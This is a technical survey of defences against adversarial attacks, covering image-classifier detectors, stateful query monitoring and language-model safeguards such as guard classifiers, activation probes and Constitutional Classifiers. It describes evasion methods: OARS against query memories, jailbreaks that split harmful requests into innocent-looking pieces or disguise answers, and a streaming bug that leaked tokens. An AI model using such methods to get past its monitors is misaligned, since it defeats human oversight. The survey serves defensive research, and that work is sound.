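Tramèr's theorem concerns the worst possible attack within a limit, and many real attacks are much weaker. A transfer attack, for example, may come from someone who doesn't know the service has a detector. In the tests above, MagNet, feature squeezing and the dropout method all caught most altered pictures from unaware attackers. Such a detector can be worthwhile for an operator who is mainly worried about ready-made attacks.

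Operators have to test these detectors with strong attacks, because detectors that caught 99% of weak attacks sometimes did far worse against stronger ones. The response to a flagged input also has to be mild, because most of these results come with false positive rates between 1% and 8%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, but even that rate is too high for a large service to refuse every flagged request.

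Detection may also help when an attack fails. Feature squeezing flagged 20% to 25% of the altered pictures that did not fool the classifier, so each failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker. This matters most for attacks that need many queries.

### Localised patches

An attacker who can't edit the image file may put a sticker on a truck before someone photographs it. Such a sticker, called an adversarial patch, can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it is confined to one region of the image. A defender can therefore remove the attack completely by covering the patch.

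A simple detector can detect a patch attack without knowing where the patch is. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and patches of up to 5 by 5, the defender moves a blank 8-by-8 mask across and down the picture in steps of 4 pixels. This gives 49 masked copies, and wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it entirely. The defender runs the classifier on every copy, accepts the label if all 49 predictions agree, and otherwise raises an alarm.

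Suppose all 49 masked copies of a clean picture of a truck get the label "truck". If an attacker adds a patch to the picture, one of the masks hides it, so that masked copy is identical to the one from the clean picture and still gets the label "truck". The detector accepts this correct label if the other 48 predictions agree, and raises an alarm if any of them differ. The attacker therefore can't get "car" accepted, whatever is on the patch and however much they know about the defence.

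The proof covers only pictures that pass the test on all 49 copies when clean. If a mask hides the part of the truck that the classifier relies on, the predictions disagree and the detector raises a false alarm on an unaltered picture. The defender must also set the maximum patch size in advance. A larger patch, or two patches far apart, can defeat the detector, and the proof doesn't cover small changes spread over the whole picture. Running the classifier 49 times per request also takes a lot of computation. Fewer, larger masks would reduce the computation but hide more of the truck.

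Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to patches. His proof depends on the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy. This removes one argument against patch detectors but doesn't show that they work. Tramèr distinguishes patch defences with a proof from those supported only by experiments, and the latter need the same adaptive testing as any other detector.

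### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent detectors have faced stronger tests than those of 2017. *USAD* (2026) compares the statistics of a set of inputs with those of clean data. Its test gives the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector, and the attacker's objective is the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\zeta_i), c_i\big) - \text{STAT}\big(D, \{x_i+\zeta_i\}\big), \qquad \lVert \zeta_i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

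Here $\zeta_i$ is the change to picture $x_i$, $c_i$ is its correct label and $D$ is the clean data. This is the same idea as Carlini and Wagner's, except that the attacker has to make a whole set of pictures look normal together.

*GeoDetect* (2026) uses LID and nearest-neighbour distances to protect models that combine images and text. In one of its adaptive tests, the attacker knows the model, the type of detector, the score and how the defender sets the threshold, but not the batch of clean images with which the detector compares each input. A defender might be able to keep that batch secret, but this would probably not hinder an attacker much, given that Carlini and Wagner defeated the density estimate on MNIST using only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used. A second test uses an attack that balances fooling the model against evading the detector.

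*GraphRectify* (2026) transfers a detector from one network to another, which would avoid training a new detector for every model. Its final test also includes attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

Other recent papers test whether a detector generalises. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold on clean images for a 2% false positive rate, then varies the dataset and the attack. Unfamiliar attacks are harder to detect than familiar ones, but in this setting they come from other standard methods, not from someone trying to evade this detector. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) claims "almost perfect accuracy" across several datasets and attacks. That claim needs Tramèr's check before anyone relies on it.

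An attack used to test a detector should at least take the detector's score into account, but it can still be too weak, as the first, failed attack on dropout showed. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends that evaluators attack each detector directly, confirm that the altered pictures stay within the stated limit, and report how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector doesn't appear strong only because the attack was weak.

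## Detecting attacks from a series of queries

An attacker with a copy of the model can test thousands of altered pictures in private. An attacker who can only use the photograph service has to run those tests on the service itself, where the operator can record the queries and look for a pattern.

### Why a black-box attack sends similar pictures

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient, which describes how changing each pixel would affect the output. Changing one value at a time would take over 3,000 queries for a single estimate on a 32 by 32 colour picture, so attacks change all the values at once. NES, a widely used attack on services that return scores, adds random noise $u_i$ to the current picture $x$, works out the loss $L$ from the scores for each noisy copy, and averages:

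$$\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

Noise that raises the loss gets more weight, so the average points roughly in the direction the attacker wants. The attacker takes a small step that way and starts again. The noisy copies have to stay close to $x$ (the size of the noise is $\sigma$), because distant pictures would give a poor estimate of the gradient at $x$.

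A label-only attacker learns less from each query, since most small changes leave the label unchanged. The boundary attack starts from a picture that the service doesn't label "truck", such as a photograph of a car, and moves it towards the truck in small steps, keeping each step only if the service still labels the result "car". In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) compared three attacks with ordinary use of ImageNet pictures and found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of normal images.

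### A memory for each account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence in which the service keeps a history of each account's queries. For each picture, the service stores only the 256 numbers that a small network, the encoder $E$, computes from it. The encoder is trained to give similar numbers to a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies, and dissimilar numbers to different pictures. The numbers for a slightly rotated picture of a truck therefore stay close to those for the original, although most of the pixels have changed.

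For each new picture $x$, the detector finds the 50 nearest encodings in the account's history, $E(x_{(1)}), \dots, E(x_{(50)})$, and computes the average distance to them:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(x_{(i)}) \rVert_2$$

If $d(x)$ is below the threshold, the service closes the account and clears its history. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if a user sent them all in random order.

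They tested the defence against label-only attacks that tried to produce a particular wrong label. The boundary attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, while a label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks triggered an alarm about every 51 queries, the earliest possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries. Both always succeeded eventually, so the defence protects the model by forcing the attacker to open hundreds of accounts for one picture.

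Chen and colleagues also designed an adapted attack, query blinding, which transforms each picture before sending it so that the queries look less alike but mostly keep their labels. With random brightness changes, NES succeeded 55% of the time and set off 264 alarms. With a network trained to produce varied copies, it succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms, so each account lasted about 138 queries before an alarm.

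The defence is cheap to run. If an account sent 1,800 pictures a minute, the most that Google's image service then allowed, the defence would have to store 5.5 gigabytes of data after 100 hours, which would cost about 14 cents a month.

The false positive rate may be higher in practice, because it was measured on CIFAR-10 pictures, which are mostly unrelated to one another. A shop that sends a still from a fixed security camera every minute would soon have 50 near-identical pictures in its history and could lose its account. The operator would have to exempt such customers or set separate thresholds for them, and an attacker might then pose as one of them.

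### One memory for all accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their defence, Blacklight, compares each query with everyone's recent queries and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them. That requires a very fast comparison, which Blacklight achieves by reducing each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, so that most tiny changes disappear.
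2. It lines up all the values in a row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It applies a one-way hash function to each window, together with a secret random value called a salt. The result is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same window and salt.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
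5. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in any one stored fingerprint.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprint usually stays the same. Changing 50 scattered values by enough that rounding doesn't remove the changes replaces up to 1,000 hashes, about a third of the total, so roughly 30 of the 50 in the fingerprint still match. With 100 scattered values, fewer than 20 match and the picture escapes detection. But each new picture must differ this much from every earlier query while staying close to the original. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew everything except the salt, the changes exceeded the permitted limit after 533 queries, before a typical attack at that time would have finished.

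In tests of five attacks on four image collections, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, though the boundary attack took 19 to 48 queries on average to detect. Blacklight flagged at least 95% of the individual queries in the other four attacks, and no attacker who carried on after rejections succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the same test on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' defence flagged under 2% of attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attackers who carried on after rejections succeeded. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the attacker had free accounts, and the earlier defence depends on accounts costing something.

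Each query's fingerprint takes up to 1,600 bytes, so a million take about 2 gigabytes. Blacklight deletes the fingerprints and changes the salt regularly, for instance once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and wait for the next reset, but with daily resets the fastest attack in the test would have taken about three years.

Li, Shan and colleagues measured a false positive rate below 0.1% for Blacklight. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) later found 0.2% on about a million small pictures. At 10 million requests a day, that rate would wrongly reject 20,000 pictures daily. As traffic grows, a shared memory holds more queries that each new picture could match, so operators should measure the rate with as many stored queries as the service will hold. Blacklight's rule would also reject an exact duplicate, such as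 a stock photograph that two customers upload. A service could safely return its earlier answer instead, since an attacker would learn nothing new from it.

### Attacks that learn from rejections

An attacker can infer from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this information in oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), a strategy they added to six existing attacks. The attacker first tries queries at different distances from the current picture to find the smallest distance at which the defence accepts most queries. The attacker then continues at that distance and replaces any query that the defence still rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the service uses.

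The researchers tested OARS against Blacklight, Chen and colleagues' defence, PIHA, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. They used 100 samples per configuration, allowed up to 100,000 queries per attack and kept the defences on throughout. Without OARS, all six attacks had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. The table gives the results with OARS and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

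| Attack | Service returns | Attacker wants | Success on CIFAR-10 (queries) | Success on ImageNet (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | A chosen label | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HSJA | Label only | A chosen label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Label only | A chosen label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Label only | Any wrong label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
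| Boundary | Label only | Any wrong label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

PIHA and IIoT-SDA did no better. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Blacklight still made attacks harder, particularly on ImageNet when the service returned only labels and the attacker was aiming for a specific label. But image services charged only $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, and Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra cost of a successful attack ranged from less than $1 to about $18.

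An attacker could defeat Chen and colleagues' defence without OARS by running the ordinary attacks and switching to a new account after each ban. This took 2 accounts for Square, 3 for SurFree and 21 for HSJA, far fewer than the 288 in the original test, because the attacks were more efficient and some had easier goals or used scores.

Feng and colleagues then tried to fix Blacklight. They raised its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 so that less similar pictures also counted as matches. This increased false positives from 0.2% to 0.9%, but all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The NES attack succeeded 99% and 96% of the time against two other kinds of image fingerprint. When the researchers combined Blacklight with PIHA, the Square attack succeeded 95% of the time.

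The defence could also hide its alarms by answering flagged queries with random labels. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker may recognise random answers from their distribution. Random answers can also help the attacker, because the service might label an unaltered image of a truck "car" when somebody sends it twice.

Closing an attacker's account reveals less about the detector than rejecting individual queries, provided the closure is delayed. Chen and colleagues suggest closing accounts only at fixed query counts, each 10% higher than the last, so that the attacker can't tell which query raised the alarm. The delay allows at most 10% more queries per account. Blacklight instead rejects queries immediately, so the attacker learns from each one, without penalty, whether it was judged too similar to earlier queries.

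### Replies since 2023

The difficulty may be partly unavoidable. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attack queries such a defence can detect at a given false positive rate, for a general class of image-comparison methods. In practice, evading detection depends on whether an attacker can make queries that differ from each other as much as honest ones do and still learn enough from the answers.

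Several newer papers claim that their defences withstand OARS. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, link each query to related earlier ones in a graph and look for suspicious structures, instead of checking only the closest match. They report better results than Blacklight and PIHA against six attacks on four datasets, in both adaptive and non-adaptive forms. *AdvQDet* (2024) compares pictures using the image encoder of CLIP, a large pretrained model. It reports detecting all six OARS attacks within three queries on average and cutting their success rate from at least 99% to 0%.

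Three queries is close to the minimum for any method that detects attacks by finding similar queries. A detector that reacts this quickly needs careful testing on honest customers who submit similar pictures. It also needs to be tested against attacks designed by people other than its inventors. Blacklight also detected every successful query-blinding attack in its own evaluation, but OARS later defeated it.

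*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a secret random element to the rounding of pixel values. It reports that OARS then settles on smaller changes, which should leave the queries more alike. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected none of the runs of a new label-only attack on ImageNet after the researchers added randomness to the attack's queries. Blacklight alone is therefore no longer a sensible choice against a capable attacker, and the newer defences lack the independent tests needed to justify relying on them.

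### Rate limits and extra accounts

A rate limit slows every attack that needs many queries, whether or not the queries look alike. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries on a service that allows each account one query a minute. The attack takes about seven days from one account, during which the operator may notice it. If the attacker splits the queries evenly across 100 accounts, it takes 100 minutes.

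The real gain from extra accounts may be a little smaller, because an attacker can send all the noisy copies for one gradient estimate at once but has to wait for the answers before taking the next step. However, many attacks need far fewer than 10,000 queries. At one query a minute from a single account, SurFree's 145 queries on CIFAR-10 take under two and a half hours, while QEBA's 37,924 on ImageNet take 26 days.

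OWASP therefore recommends an overall cap on use as well as a limit for each account. An overall cap can help a small service with steady traffic. For a service with 10 million requests a day, an attack of 10,000 queries is 0.1% of a day's traffic, and no workable cap would stop it. Such a service has to make accounts harder to obtain, for example through identity checks, or detect when several accounts are sending versions of the same picture, as Blacklight tries to do.

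Some services can't impose a strict limit at all. OWASP names emergency dispatch and security systems that have to analyse all traffic.

### Attacks that need few queries or none

Query memories and rate limits cannot detect a transfer attack, because the attacker sends the target model only the finished adversarial picture. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the protected model on adversarial examples made with several other models. In their test, this reduced the success rate of one transfer attack from 59% to 16%, but raised the error rate on normal pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

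An attacker who will accept any misclassified picture needs no special method. A classifier with 92% accuracy gets about one normal picture in 13 wrong, so the attacker can send unrelated photographs until one is misclassified.

OWASP estimates that an adversarial patch takes tens of queries. Membership inference, which finds out whether a given record was in the training data, can take a single query if the attacker has a particular person in mind. Prompt injection may take dozens or hundreds of attempts, but many attackers reuse text that has worked elsewhere.

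Model extraction, which copies a model from its answers, needs many queries, but they tend to be spread widely over the possible inputs, so a detector that looks for close neighbours could miss them completely. PRADA, an earlier defence against extraction, raises an alarm when the distances between an account's queries don't follow a normal distribution. According to Chen and colleagues, an attacker can get around it by adding dummy queries that make the distances fit that distribution.

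### Monitoring accounts and batches of language-model requests

Similarity between queries is a weaker sign of an attack for language models. Programmers send almost the same prompt thousands of times with different data, and an attacker can reword a request completely without changing its purpose. Operators can instead combine the alarms from guard classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether to block a request or an answer.

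Suppose an automated search for a jailbreak takes 100,000 requests, and a guard classifier flags a tenth of them. The search produces 10,000 flags, while the same number of honest requests would produce 50 at a false positive rate of 0.05%. If the attacker spreads the requests evenly over 1,000 accounts, each account sends 100 requests and gets about 10 flags, compared with an average of 0.05 for an honest account sending as many. Account-level monitoring, which adds up the flags for each account, would easily catch this. The attacker would need 10,000 accounts to average only one flag per account.

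Batch-level monitoring examines many requests together, including requests from different accounts. Counting flagged requests is enough to detect a fast attack. If the service normally has 5,000 false alarms a day, an attack that adds 10,000 flagged requests in one day is obvious. Spread over 100 days, the same attack adds only 2% to the daily total, and the operator has to find what the flagged requests have in common, such as wording, payment details or timing.

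Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, report that an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute defeated a leading developer's guard classifier. The only feedback the attack used was whether the classifier had flagged each request, but it needed about 660,000 queries, sent from accounts exempt from bans. The researchers conclude that defences which judge one interaction at a time also need batch-level monitoring, because such an attack is hard to stop in any single interaction but sets off many flags. They did not test a batch monitor, so its detection rate against an attacker who spreads the queries over many ordinary accounts is unknown. The monitor also has to detect the attack while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, because someone who already has a working one may need only one request from a new account.

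*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies query memory to the narrower problem of detecting attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Its detector, AdvGuard, builds a graph that links a user's queries by similarity of meaning, then looks for patterns in it. It can miss attacks in very short sessions, which may have too few queries to form a pattern, and heavily disguised queries make the similarity measure less reliable. An attacker could also try to avoid detection by paraphrasing queries or using several identities. The paper argues that this would require more queries and make it harder to piece the answers together. That seems plausible for a long secret, but less so for one that a single lucky question could reveal.

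### The privacy cost of keeping logs

All these methods require the operator to store some information about past requests. Blacklight's records reveal the least, because its salted hashes are hard to turn back into images and are deleted at each reset. Chen and colleagues' method saves space by storing encodings instead of whole images, but the encodings still show which customers sent similar images.

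Monitoring a language model usually requires storing the text of conversations, because a reviewer can't judge from a hash whether a flagged conversation was an attack. If a customer appeals against a ban, somebody also needs to read what was said. A stolen log could therefore expose medical questions, company secrets or information about people who never used the service.

Deleting logs early limits that damage but helps patient attackers, because a monitor that keeps logs for only one day can't connect requests sent a week apart. According to OWASP, operators may also have to keep some records for several years under the EU's AI Act and its rules on the digital resilience of financial firms, while privacy law can limit what they retain.

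An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. It can keep times, account identifiers and flags for several months, because they take little space and are enough to count alarms over that time. It can keep the full text of flagged requests for as long as a review or appeal might take, with access restricted to the reviewers, and delete the text of unflagged requests within days. If an attack comes to light months later, however, investigators will have the text of only those requests that a detector flagged at the time.

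## Screening requests and answers of language models

Operators monitor a chatbot's accounts by adding up alarms from checks on individual requests and answers. Some checks take a few lines of code, while others need a second language model. Operators usually combine several.

| Check | What it reads | When it runs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character normalisation | The request | Before the model answers | Almost none |
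| Perplexity filter | The request | Before the model answers | One pass through a language model, which can be small |
| Guard classifier | The request, the answer or both | Before, during or after the answer | A pass through another language model for every text it checks |
| Activation probe | The protected model's activations | While the model reads and writes | Thousands of times less than a small guard classifier |

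A company that rents a model through a programming interface can add the first three itself, but adding a probe requires access to the model's internals.

### Normalisation and perplexity

Normalisation rewrites a text into a standard form before any detector examines it. A filter trained on ordinary spelling may miss a word that is encoded, has invisible characters between its letters or contains look-alike letters from another alphabet. OWASP lists normalising the input among the responses to suspicious activity that let the system continue with the request. Normalisation takes so little computation that an operator might as well apply it to every text.

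However, normalising can change the meaning of legitimate text. For example, one common Unicode rule turns x² into x2, which alters a mathematics question. The operator can avoid this by normalising only the filter's copy, but then the filter and the model receive different texts, and an attacker can look for a prompt that is harmless in one version and harmful in the other. Running the filter on both versions reduces that risk but doubles the filter's computation.

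Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a request of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter raises an alarm when the perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Perplexity filters work against attacks like GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), in which a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The strings usually look like gibberish. Suppose a request has 40 tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each, and the attack adds 20 tokens with a probability of 1 in 5,000 each. The perplexity rises from 20 to about 126. If the request has 400 tokens, the same string raises it only to about 26. The filter should therefore also score short stretches of text,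 because the string alone has a perplexity of 5,000.

A jailbreak in fluent prose has normal perplexity and passes a perplexity filter. Program code, part numbers and languages that the scoring model handles poorly can cause false alarms. An attacker who knows about the filter can also search for adversarial strings with low perplexity. A perplexity filter therefore stops one family of ready-made attacks with few resources, but does not do much more.

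### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier classifies a text by its meaning. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early and widely used example. It is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned for this task. The operator gives it a list of forbidden categories along with a request or an exchange, and it generates "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. The probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. The operator can change the categories without retraining because they are part of the prompt, though the guard may be less reliable on categories that were not in its training data.

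Checking the request before the model starts can prevent a harmful answer altogether, but it delays the answer to every harmless request. The answer gives the guard better evidence of harm than the request does. If the guard waits until the answer is complete, though, the user either sees nothing until then or has already read it.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one guard for requests and another for answers. The guards were meant to stop universal jailbreaks that get a model to explain how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A non-expert trying to build such a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't check whether they were right, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of limited use.

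The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, which kinds of content are allowed and which are forbidden. The example for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests in all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. The researchers then vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless requests from contractors to reduce false alarms. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

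For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which meant a single strategy that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, 183 of them were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gives, the best attempt got six answers.

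Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak for some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. This criticism is fair if a single answer could do serious harm. The prize rules are better suited to Anthropic's main concern, a novice who needs help with many steps.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers and tested them on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. The model with the new classifiers needed 23.7% more computation than the unprotected model. Its refusal rate on real traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

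The system had blocked 95% of a fixed set of synthetic prompts, but people who could experiment did better against it. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants who got past at least the first of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it considered borderline. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

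### Judging an answer as the model writes it

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still generating it. Anthropic's first output classifier therefore estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. In training, the researchers compare the estimate $p_t$ after each token $t$ with the label $y$ of the whole text, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not:

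$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, weighted by $\lambda$.

An activation probe can do the same job far more cheaply, because the protected model has already computed everything the probe needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's January 2026 paper on the successor system, describes a linear probe. It joins the activations from all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes

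$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. The probe's logit $z_t$ is positive if the text looks more likely harmful than not.

A single odd token can produce a very high logit, and one alarm is enough to stop an answer. The researchers therefore average the logits over a window of $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

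Suppose 15 harmless tokens have logits of −4 and one odd token has a logit of 8. Without averaging, the probe would give a 99.97% probability of harm at that token. Averaging the 16 logits gives −3.25, or a probability of about 4%. Averaging also delays detection. If the answer turns harmful and each new token has a logit of 4, the average needs 14 such tokens to reach 3, or a probability of 95%. The user might see about ten words of harmful text in that time. In the researchers' tests, performance was best with a window of around 16 tokens.

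In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average. Each new average is a weighted mix of the previous one and the latest logit, so the system stores only one number between tokens.

The label causes another difficulty because it applies to the whole exchange. Two answers may start with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. If the training treats every token equally, it pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers weight each token's loss instead:

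$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit into a probability, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A token with an average logit of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −4. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for rating the opening paragraph as harmless, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

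The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak earlier systems. Roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, a better result than a small guard classifier achieved and almost as good as that of one about three times larger, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard classifiers did, even though the researchers had set all the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

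For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper estimates that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter guard would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

### Anthropic's 2026 system

Further testing of the 2025 design had found two weaknesses, both caused by judging requests and answers separately. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the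 model's ability.

They first replaced the two guards with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request, then keeps checking the answer together with the request as the model writes. This raised the cost of the safeguard by half. To reduce it, they put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. In the final version, a probe does the first check. When its score is high enough, a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

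$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining them helps because their scores on jailbreak attempts agree less than those of two guard classifiers, so they are less likely to miss the same attack.

Anthropic tested each version with a bounty programme that paid up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round. Participants had to use one strategy to get the model to answer eight questions. Language models graded each answer against a list of details that an unprotected model had supplied, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

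| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

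The saving in computation is the clearest result. The final system uses about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier does. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The new architecture reduced refusals, but by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%. But when the researchers rebuilt the original design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of live requests, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. The final system refuses slightly more requests than the two versions before it.

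The evidence on robustness is even weaker, because there were so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems in the table were equally vulnerable per query, a result at least this favourable to the last one would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed half the questions and the reward rules between rounds. Still, four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older design drew answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each, while the exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find. The bounty programme found none in the last two rounds.

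According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme, with 569,000 queries, had therefore missed attacks that better-equipped people could find. The final system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of bounty testing, but the paper reports no separate results from such experts attacking it.

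Ordinary software bugs can also defeat a good classifier. During the first bounty programme, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier flagged the answer. Testers should therefore attack the complete service, including the part that stops the answer.

### Topic filters at other developers and in newer models

OpenAI also uses a two-stage design. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, citing OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, reports that a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology, and only content that does goes to a second classifier, which uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A topic is probably easier to define than an attack, but a harmful request that doesn't look like biology will never reach OpenAI's second classifier.

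Readers of a system card should check whether a recall figure (the true positive rate) applies to one stage or to the whole system. If a topic filter catches 95% of harmful requests and a second classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches about 86%. Readers should also check whether the test requests came from people trying to evade the filter. Anthropic's figure for vulnerabilities per thousand queries measures something different from recall on a fixed set of prompts, so comparing the two can't show which developer's filter is better.

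A topic filter can also make the final decision, but this causes many more false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 so that almost all biology queries went to the fallback model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and wanted to make the model available for other subjects. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it is retraining the classifiers to reduce false positives and using signals of how trustworthy an account is. These signals should help established researchers more than new customers, and they give attackers a reason to take over a trusted account.

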